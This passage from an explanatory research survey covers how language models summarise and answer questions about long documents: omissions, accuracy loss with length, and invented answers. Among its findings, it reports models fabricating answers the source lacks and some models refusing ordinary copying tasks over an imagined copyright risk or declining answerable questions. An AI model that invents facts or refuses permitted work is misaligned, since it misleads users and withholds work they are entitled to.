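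The matcher's errors matter less for comparisons than for the individual percentages. If it misses a fifth of true matches everywhere, every summary will seem to skip more than it does, but the ranking should stay the same. The ranking could still be misleading if the matcher handles the models' broader sentences differently from Wikipedia's. The experts' test used only Wikipedia summaries, so it can't rule that out.

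An ending may also deserve extra space, since the plot resolves there. Wikipedia's editors seem to agree, though they give it less space than the models do. Whether the models' heavier emphasis makes a summary worse depends on the reader. The same emphasis would do more harm in a summary of a document whose last pages are annexes, but this study didn't test whether it carries over from novels.

The best-supported finding is that supplying the text shifts summaries towards the end of the book. This finding comes from comparing the same models on the same novels with the same matcher, so a general bias in the matcher or in Wikipedia can't easily explain it. Matching errors also can't easily explain the large gap between the small models and the two strongest. The results don't support the general claim that models skip more of a book than people do, because GPT 5.4 skipped less.

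### Why software struggles to find omissions

A chapter map shows which chapters a summary skips, but not which important facts the summary omits from the chapters it mentions. One way to find these omissions is to give a second model the source and the summary and ask what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of this task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models the original and edited versions together, and asked for the missing lines. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have found every gap.

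Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 score of 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on code. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much harder deletions are to detect, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a nineteenth-century poem, whereas a poem with a line missing can still read smoothly.

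Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because attention works by giving weight to words in the text, and a deletion leaves no words to weight. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line" to test this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. The result fits their explanation, but the marker also showed where each gap was, which would help under almost any explanation.

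Newer models have largely solved the simplest parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a re-run of the test with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only after the researchers split long inputs into blocks of 80 rows and repeated failed runs. On code, it scored 45 in one version of the test and 23 in another. It found nearly all the missing lines of code, but listed 13 to 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. There seem to be no published scores for the flagship models of late 2026, and AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks 2025 models highest.

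Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about summaries. A 600-token summary of a novel is meant to leave out more than 99 percent of the text, and a list of everything missing would be almost as long as the book, so a useful checker has to find the few omissions that matter.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking a model what is missing. They choose a fact in the source, change it, and measure whether the summary becomes less likely as a continuation of the source. Suppose a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and the summary repeats the figure. If the researchers change the transcript to "two thirds", the summary no longer fits, and a language model will assign its words a lower probability. A summary that says only "a large share" fits both versions about equally well, so its probability should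 hardly change. The measure is:

change = L(summary | original source) − L(summary | altered source)

L is the average log probability that the model assigns to each token of the summary, given the source and the tokens before it. If L changes little when a fact is replaced, this suggests that the summary left the fact out. The researchers average over up to three replacements so that the result depends less on any one of them.

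The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed only in whether they contained the chosen fact. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random summary with an omission as more suspicious than a random complete one, so guessing gives 0.5. With four small open-weight models, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, while the best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But much of the advantage came from wording. After they subtracted the effect of rephrasing the source without changing its meaning, a simpler version with one replacement per fact scored only about 0.6.

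The method is also far from ready for books. It needs access to a model's token probabilities, and each test used at most 3,500 characters of source text, about two pages. A more basic limit is that someone has to name the fact to check, and a person who already knows which facts matter can look for them in the summary without the method.

A model could supply the list of facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well models notice missing facts in notes that summarise medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fact and had a GPT model score each note against the transcript. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the model gave it the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, depending on how they asked. When the flawed note was missing a fact, this fell to between 50 and 63 percent, where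 guessing would give 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports something similar for lists of acceptable answers. A leading model was no more likely to report a gap when one had been planted than when the list was complete.

The model did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 37 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of complete ones. It caught 53 percent of omissions when no trace of the fact remained in the note. People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and other errors.

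A medical consultation yields about 39 facts worth checking. A novel would yield many more, and a model that overlooks a chapter when summarising may also overlook it when listing the facts. The facts would also need ranking, because no summary could include them all. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same medical details, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.18. Another pair of models, given written grading rules, reached 0.66. Such rules are easier to write for medicine, where leaving out a drug allergy can harm a patient, than for a novel, where people who have read the whole book can disagree about what matters.

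## Experiments that hold the task fixed and change only the length

Length is hard to isolate in studies of novels because longer books usually have more characters and events, which may make questions about them harder. NoCha's short-story test avoided this problem by putting each story inside a long collection. Other researchers have built experiments on the same idea, taking a question and the passage that answers it, adding other text, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

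An experimenter could give the model only the three sentences from page 500 of the bridge report and ask how many cables had corroded. She would then ask again with 10,000 tokens of the report around those sentences, and again with 100,000. The correct answer is "two" every time and is in the same sentence, so any fall in accuracy is due to the added text.

The added text can keep the model from finding the right passage, or contain similar statements that the model mistakes for the answer. It might also weaken the model's reasoning after the model has found the passage. Experimenters try to separate these effects by varying the type of text they add and where they place the evidence within it.

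Researchers first studied how the position of the evidence affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant passage to different points in the input. Models answered most accurately when it was near the beginning or the end, and least accurately when it was in the middle.

### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits commercially from evidence that long inputs harm accuracy. It has published its code, so others can check the results.

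Chroma started from the popular "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. The leading models were nearly perfect at this by 2025, but Chroma suspected that the test was too easy, partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence.

The company therefore wrote a question about the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, and eight sentences that answered it, some in words close to the question and some much less directly. It hid them in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and did the same with a second question and a collection of research papers. It measured how close each sentence was to its question by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity close to 1. The eight sentences for the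 essays had similarities to their question of 0.445 to 0.775.

Chroma tested each combination at eight lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions. In short texts, the better models did well even with the least direct sentences. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for these sentences than for the close matches. Indirect wording alone can't explain the drop, because the same models did well with the same sentences in short texts. The sentence's position made no notable difference, so the U shape does not appear in every task.

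The company then added near-matches, which it calls distractors. The correct sentence said that the classmate's best tip was to write every week. One distractor gave a tip from a college professor instead, and another gave a classmate's tip that the speaker no longer believed in. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A real report is full of such near-matches. The bridge inquiry, for example, might describe a dozen inspections, each with a date and a number of cables.

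The oddest result is that all 18 models Chroma tested did better when the text surrounding a stray sentence was shuffled than when it was a coherent essay. One would expect the sentence to stand out more in the coherent essay. If this result holds more widely, tests that pad their inputs with disconnected sentences make long documents look easier than they are.

In a test closer to ordinary use, the company asked models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered from either the full history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging 300. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason at length before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. Length was not the only difference, because the full histories sometimes contained misleading passages, but most long documents contain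 them too.

The gap was widest for the Claude models, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both dates, which were six days apart.

In Chroma's last experiment, the model had to copy a sequence of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single different word in it, such as "apples". The sequences ran from 25 to 10,000 words. All the models copied less accurately as the sequence grew, and they were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. Most of the Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the text, typically once the sequence reached about 500 to 750 words. This test is weaker evidence about reading than the others are, because the output grows along with the input and the errors may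 arise in the writing.

Some models refused to copy the text, including GPT-4.1 in 2.55 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4 in 2.89 percent. In one case Opus 4 cited the risk of reproducing copyrighted material, although the text consisted of "San Francisco" 24 times and "sf" once. Chroma left out GPT-3.5 Turbo because a content filter blocked 60 percent of its attempts. So a model's stated reason for refusing, or an error that mentions a filter, doesn't prove that the text contained anything sensitive.

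### Length still hurts when the model can find the evidence

Most of Chroma's results would make sense if the models had simply failed to find the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length does damage even when they can find it. ("Retrieval" in their title means locating a passage within the context window, not the separate search software described earlier.)

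The researchers used four kinds of short problem: adding up three numbers from a list of 50, school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and small programming tasks. They put the necessary information first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. The table shows their results for two small open-weight models.

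| Model and task | Accuracy, nothing added | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens added | Exact recital, 30,000 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Mistral 7B, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 70.6% | 36.4% | 84.6% |
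| Mistral 7B, knowledge | 54.1% | 33.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

Most strikingly, Mistral recited the list perfectly 99 percent of the time but got almost every sum wrong. The title's phrase "perfect retrieval" is somewhat overstated for the other rows, because recital also became less reliable in several of them. On the knowledge questions, for instance, Mistral's recital fell by 29 points, which may explain much of its loss there. Recital and problem-solving were also tested in separate runs, so a model that could recite the evidence when asked may still have overlooked it when solving the problem.

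Du and colleagues then made the added text less and less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later masked the filler, which means that the model could give it no attention at all and saw only a large gap between information and question. In a further version they put the blank spaces first, so that the information stood directly before the question. These are the changes in Llama's accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens added:

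| What the researchers added | Sums | Mathematics | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Blank spaces in between | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Masked text in between | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Blank spaces before both | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |

On the sums, distraction and distance both seem to matter, because the loss shrank when blank spaces replaced the essays and shrank again when the numbers moved next to the question. Neither change made much difference on the knowledge questions. The masked version sometimes hurt performance more than the essays did. A text with a 30,000-token gap is unlike a model's usual input, so that row's results may partly reflect how models react to strange input.

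The commercial models' scores were much steadier. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The researchers did not run the recital test on these models, which sometimes refused to recite text from a long input. The best evidence that length alone harms performance therefore comes from two small models, with inputs about a quarter as long as a novel.

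The proposed remedy is to have the model first copy out the passages that bear on the question. The software then starts a fresh request containing only those passages and the question, so the model solves a shorter problem. On the mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points, from 68.4 to 72.4 percent, on a test of answering from many documents totalling 32,000 tokens.

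This can only work if the model finds the passages. It suits a question with a short answer somewhere in the bridge report. A summary requires the model to use most of the report, so copying out the relevant passages would save nothing.

### What has changed by late 2026

Larger and newer open-weight models still lose accuracy with length. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 in October, using tests that included NoLiMa and BABILong. NoLiMa removes the shared wording between question and evidence. For example, a question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only evidence in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. BABILong hides simple facts in long documents. Both models did worse as the text grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

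Duan and colleagues also found the U shape on the BABILong questions that depend on a single fact, where both models were least accurate when that fact was near the middle of the text. Chroma found no such effect in its search task, so whether position matters evidently depends on the task, and possibly on the model. Duan and colleagues tested lengths only up to about 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how large either effect would be in a whole book.

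*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates length from the number of reasoning steps. In its tests, models judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical statements. In the original version, the text held only what the proof needed, so longer proofs always came with longer texts. The researchers then wrote 50 long sets of statements and asked questions about each that took 0 to 10 steps to answer. For the same number of steps, the four models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were less accurate with the longer text. Length and number of steps had effects of similar size.

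The leading commercial models have improved much more, at least on one demanding search test. OpenAI's MRCR v2 contains a long series of requests and replies, in which eight requests have the same form. For example, eight requests might ask for a poem about rain, and the model has to reproduce the fifth poem. The other seven poems are near-matches, so the model can't find the right one by looking for a sentence that seems out of place. The scores below for the first four models come from CodingFleet, a software company's blog that repeats figures from an OpenAI announcement, and those for the last two come from OpenAI. A dash means the source gives no score.

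| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 percent on the shortest version (4,000 to 8,000 tokens) and more than 60 points lower on the longest. GPT-6 Astra does almost as well on the longest version as on the shortest. The best models can now find a particular item among several similar ones in a document as long as *War and Peace*.

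Claude models have also done well on GraphWalks, another long-input test, though less evenly. The input is a long list of links between points with meaningless names. In the easier task, the model has to list every point that links to a given one. In the harder task, it has to follow the links outwards from a starting point. According to Agentpedia, which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the easier task with a million tokens. On the harder one, it scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Chroma points out that a longer list in GraphWalks makes the task itself harder, because there is a bigger network to explore, so that drop may not be due to length.

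OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published scores by length for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and no one seems to have repeated the experiments by Chroma or by Du and colleagues on models of this class. The commercial models of 2024 and 2025 already lost less than the small open-weight ones, so today's flagships probably lose less than those two studies found.

### Proposed causes

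One explanation is that the words in a long text compete for attention. The model calculates the attention weights from a score for each preceding token, and they always add up to 1:

weight of one token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose one token matters and scores 10, while all the others score 0. Among 1,000 other tokens it gets 96 percent of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 18 percent. A model could avoid this dilution by learning to give the important token a score of 20, which would keep more than 99.9 percent of the weight on it even among 100,000 others. Real models also make many such calculations side by side, so the example shows only how dilution could arise.

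Competition for attention would explain why Chroma's distractors did harm, since near-matches should attract high attention scores. It would also explain why Llama lost fewer points on the sums when blank spaces replaced the essays. But accuracy still fell when the filler was masked and could not compete for attention at all. Competition is therefore a well-supported cause but not the only one, at least in small models.

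A second explanation is how models track position. Many use a method called RoPE, which adjusts the attention calculation according to how far apart two tokens are. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a way to tailor this adjustment to the question. On NoLiMa, this technique raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 28.5 to 46.1 percent.

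That is strong evidence that how a model handles position affects how well it uses the information it is given, but weaker evidence about the effect of length. Without the change, the model's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000. With the change, it fell from 56.5 to 29.1 percent. The model did better at every length, but its accuracy still dropped by about half.

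The third explanation is that most training texts are short, so models get little practice at connecting passages tens of thousands of tokens apart. Du and colleagues favour a version of this, in which models handle distant positions worse because positions are unevenly represented in the training data. This would explain the losses with masked text, and perhaps the steadier results of commercial models, whose developers may have trained them on more long material. The support is indirect because Du and colleagues did not train any models to test the explanation. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different proportions of long text.

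GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a steep decline is not inevitable for language models, at least in search. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement what produced the improvement, so we don't know which of the three causes mattered most. None of the three explains why models do better with shuffled text. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may influence attention, but did not investigate how.

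### Why finding a sentence is a weak test of analysing a book

A search test specifies what the model must find. Even in MRCR, the request gives the kind of item and its number in the series, and the correct answer is an exact copy of that item. But someone who asks why the county never repaired its bridge doesn't identify the relevant passages, so the model has to recognise them, connect them, and notice if a later one changes the meaning of an earlier one.

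A model's score on a search test can hide how much accuracy it loses on other tasks as the text gets longer. On a needle test that asks for several hidden values, the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.0 percent at 4,000 tokens and 81.2 percent at 64,000. On NoLiMa, which requires one extra inference, the same model had lost more than half of its accuracy by 32,000 tokens.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured what else makes a question about a long text hard. They collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and located the evidence for each answer. One of their measures is dispersion, or how widely the evidence is scattered:

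dispersion = other text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all other text in the document

In the bridge report, a question that page 500 answers on its own has a dispersion of 0. A question about the inspection date has a dispersion of 0.83, because the model needs both page 100 and the annex on page 850 to answer it correctly, and 749 of the report's 898 other pages lie between them.

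Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open-weight models. Within each source, they compared texts a quarter of the way up the range of lengths with texts three quarters of the way up. The expected score was 1.1 points lower for the longer texts when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points lower when it was widely scattered. They call the second decline sharp, which seems too strong for two points. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size because it was the same for all four models, although for some the difference could have been chance.

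Other demands on the model mattered about as much as length. Models scored lower when a question needed more evidence or more steps of reasoning, and these effects added up. The researchers picked out 164 questions that were above the middle for their source in the amount of evidence needed, how widely it was spread and the number of reasoning steps, but extreme in none of these. Models scored 5.4 points below average on these questions. Many questions about a novel or an inquiry report are probably like this.

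This study compared different questions instead of adding text to the same ones, so unmeasured differences between the questions could explain some of the pattern. It also tests only a mild version of what analysing a book requires. For half of its questions, the evidence made up at most 0.66 percent of the text, equivalent to about six pages of the 900-page bridge report. A model could answer all such questions well and still write a poor summary, because a summary requires weighing up the other 894 pages too.

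## Invented answers about things the documents do not contain

Nearly all the questions in those experiments had an answer in the text. People who ask about a long document often don't know whether it contains the answer. A resident might ask when the chief engineer warned the county about the bridge, although the inquiry report records no such warning. The model should say that the report doesn't mention a warning, since any date it gave would be made up.

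Testing whether models invent answers is laborious with real documents, because someone has to confirm that the answer appears nowhere in them. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided this work by generating the documents from a list of known facts. The study covers 35 open-weight models and used 172 billion tokens, mostly from the models repeatedly reading the same documents.

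### Documents made from a database

Roig had introduced the method, called RIKER, two months earlier in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). It has four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and records which details each document will leave out.
2. The program turns these facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations by filling in templates. It varies the style and the order of sections, but no language model writes any of the text.
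3. It generates questions and their correct answers from the same database.
4. It compares each model's replies with the stored answers, so the scoring needs no human or AI judge.

The same people appear across the documents, as in a real company's files. An agent who closes a lease may also have written a field report and received an evaluation.

Most of the questions have an answer in the documents, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Some of the others ask about a lease between parties who appear nowhere in the documents. Their names come from the unused part of the program's name list, so they look as plausible as the names that do appear. The rest ask about a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The correct reply to both kinds is "unknown" or "not applicable", and the fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model gets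 wrong.

### How often the models invented an answer

Roig tested all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents. Many could not take longer inputs, so Roig tested only 26 with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. The table gives fabrication rates for eight of the models. Each figure comes from the settings and hardware that gave that model its lowest rate, so ordinary users should expect somewhat higher rates.

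| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

The lowest rate of invented answers among the models nearly tripled between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens every model tested was above 10 percent. The 200,000-token result overstates the effect of length, because the four models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, rose by only about two percentage points from 128,000.

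Comparing each model with itself at different lengths is fairer. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers rose for 19 of the 26 models, and the median change was an increase of about 4 points. Between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, it rose for 9 of 11, with a median increase of 6 points. The smallest changes may be noise, since one model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same hardware.

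The choice of model mattered more than length. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers almost quadrupled as length increased, but Llama 3.3 70B invented answers more than three times as often at 32,000 tokens as GLM 4.5 Air did at 128,000. GLM 4.6 is the main reason not to rely on a test at one length, because it was among the better models at 32,000 tokens but the worst at 200,000.

The number of test questions also matters. In the earlier RIKER paper, Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9 percent at 32,000 tokens, based on about 11 unanswerable questions. Roig suspected there were too few questions, and the rate of 7 percent in the larger study supports this.

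### What a 10 percent rate means

A fabrication rate applies only to questions that have no answer in the text:

expected inventions = number of questions × share with no answer × fabrication rate

Suppose two people each ask 100 questions about the bridge report, using a model that invents answers to 10 percent of the questions the report doesn't answer. The first is a resident who has seen the table of contents and asks mostly about things the report covers. The report doesn't answer 5 of her questions, so she can expect 0.5 invented replies on average. The second is a lawyer looking for warnings, meetings and payments that may never have happened. If the report doesn't answer 50 of his questions, he can expect 5 invented replies on average.

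The difference is even larger as a share of the specific answers, which are the ones they might rely on. If the model gets every question that the report answers right, the resident receives 95.5 specific answers on average, and about 0.5 percent of them are invented. The lawyer receives 55, and 9 percent are invented. Both would also get some wrong answers to questions that the report does answer, since accuracy on those falls with length too.

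### Why finding facts and holding back are separate skills

Testing only whether models can find facts in the text would miss a large difference between Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air. At 32,000 tokens, they answered 90 and 91 percent of questions about a single document correctly. But Llama invented answers to half of the questions whose answers were not in the text, while GLM 4.5 Air did so for only 3 percent.

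Part of the reason may be that a model needs only one matching passage to find a rent, but to conclude that a lease has no pet deposit, it has to rule out the rest of the text, including the pet deposits in other leases. A model that returns the closest match will often find the right rent, but it will do badly at recognising that a deposit is missing.

Training is probably another part. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that a common training method gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, which is never less than the 0 points for not answering. A penalty of *c* points for wrong answers changes the calculation:

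expected score for guessing = p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p* is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should be more than 50 percent sure before it answers, and with a penalty of 100 points, more than 99 percent. But when the researchers announced penalties as high as 100 on school mathematics problems, leading models still rarely declined to answer. Evidently, a new scoring rule in the instructions could not undo their tendency to answer. This fits Roig's finding that a model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did, since models in a family tend to share training methods.

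A low fabrication rate does not by itself show that a model is reliable, because a model that always replied "unknown" would have a rate of zero. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, fell from 47 percent at 32,000 tokens to 28 percent at 128,000, but even at 32,000 tokens it could answer only about 15 percent of the single-document questions.

### What temperature did

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature *T* determines how strongly it favours the highest:

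probability of a token = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92 percent of the time at 0.4. At 0 it always picks the first. Many developers choose 0 for factual work because they assume that less randomness means fewer invented answers.

Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the lowest fabrication rate came at one of the three higher settings. Roig's conclusion that a temperature of 0 can increase fabrication for most models is too strong. If temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would have the lowest rate in about three quarters of the combinations, or 67 or 68 of the 90, so a temperature of 0 did better than chance would predict.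 Most of the differences were small.

Temperature had a clearer effect on a different fault, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its output limit. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59 percent of its replies with a temperature of 0 and in 0.05 percent with a temperature of 1. The randomness added by a higher temperature can break the loop.

### Limits of the test, and newer models

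RIKER's documents are simpler than most real ones. They are all in English and contain no scanning errors or contradictions. They are also short, averaging about 300 tokens in the first RIKER paper's 200,000-token collection of 637 documents, so the results may not carry over to a single long narrative. It is easier to establish that a standard lease lacks a clause than that a 900-page report never mentions a warning, because a witness might refer to the warning in passing.

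Roig wrote both papers alone and works for Kamiwaza, which sells AI software to businesses. When the larger study came out, nobody had reproduced the results with a different method. The larger study included no closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) filled part of that last gap in June. Lewis's employer, the analysis firm Signal65, produced the report in partnership with Kamiwaza, so it is not an independent check. It covers 91 models, counting different settings of the same model separately. The fabrication rates below are 100 percent minus the accuracy on questions with no answer.

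| Model and setting | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 15.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 18.5% | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 28.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 14.4% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 69.5% |

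The finding that every model invents answers more than 10 percent of the time at 200,000 tokens is out of date. Of the 54 models and settings that Lewis tested at that length, 18 had rates below 10 percent, and the rates of the two best in the table did not rise with length. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered cut its rate by nine tenths, but letting Qwen3.6 27B do so doubled its rate. There seem to be no RIKER results for the flagship models of late 2026.

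Models can do much worse on harder questions. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models on long patient histories. Some questions called for a conclusion that the history did not support. On these, the models averaged 14.8 percent correct with the full history in the context window, and 33.5 percent with retrieval that searched by meaning.

### Telling or training a model to say "not in the document"

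The cheapest remedy is an instruction. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, added invented facts to the novels of Honoré de Balzac and asked four models about them, along with questions designed to tempt the models into making something up. They asked once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to say so if the answer was not in the text. These are the results with each model's window full:

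| Model and length | No fabrication: ordinary prompt | No fabrication: with instruction | Stated facts found: ordinary prompt | Stated facts found: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 86% | 86% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini, 272,000 tokens | 73% | 90% | 89% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 tokens | 78% | 77% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 tokens | 84% | 87% | 99% | 97% |

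The instruction made a large difference only to GPT-5 mini, which invented less but also failed to report many facts that were in the text. With the instruction, the resident with 5 unanswerable questions in 100 would get about one fewer invented answer and 16 fewer correct ones. The lawyer would get about 8 fewer of each. He might still want the instruction if an invented payment would do him more harm than a missed one. GPT-5 mini also graded all the answers, including its own, so small differences in the table mean little.

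Training can teach the distinction more directly. In *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), researchers took questions with known supporting passages and, in half of the examples, replaced those passages with related but unhelpful ones. They avoided irrelevant passages because a model could easily spot those without learning to judge the evidence. The model earned 0.5 points for using the required format and 1 point for correctly judging whether the evidence was sufficient. It could earn more for a good quotation and answer, but only if it had correctly judged the evidence sufficient. With 2,000 annotated examples, a small model trained this way achieved higher overall accuracy than much larger ones. The texts were short retrieved passages, so it is unclear how well the skill would transfer to a whole book.

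Some models identify in their reasoning that information is missing and then answer anyway, as *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes. The paper's remedy is to make the model first state whether the question is answerable. The main reward is 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a needless refusal. A model that could solve every answerable question should therefore decline only if it estimates the chance that information is missing at above two thirds. This scoring discourages excessive caution but still rewards a fair amount of guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for evidence themselves. Developers mostly train these models to match a correct answer.

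Even perfect training would not help with text the model never received. If software cut off part of the bridge report, "The answer isn't in the pages I received" would be an accurate reply, but the model can give it only if the software marks that pages are missing.

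## Letting the model choose what to read

A model that chooses what to read may never open some parts of a document. In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues found that this rarely reduces accuracy, and concluded that models can manage without long contexts. But in January 2026, *SagaScale* had reported that several models answered questions about novels much better with the whole book in the context window.

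### How a model works from a file

In the November experiments, the model starts with the question, the file names and an instruction to read only what it needs. It then runs commands. One of them, grep, searches an entire file for a given word, but only the matching lines enter the context window. Another displays up to 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, from any point in the file.

For one question, the model had to translate a sentence from a language called Kalamang, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched the grammar for a word from the sentence, then used the line number to open a passage of 36 lines, out of about 19,000.

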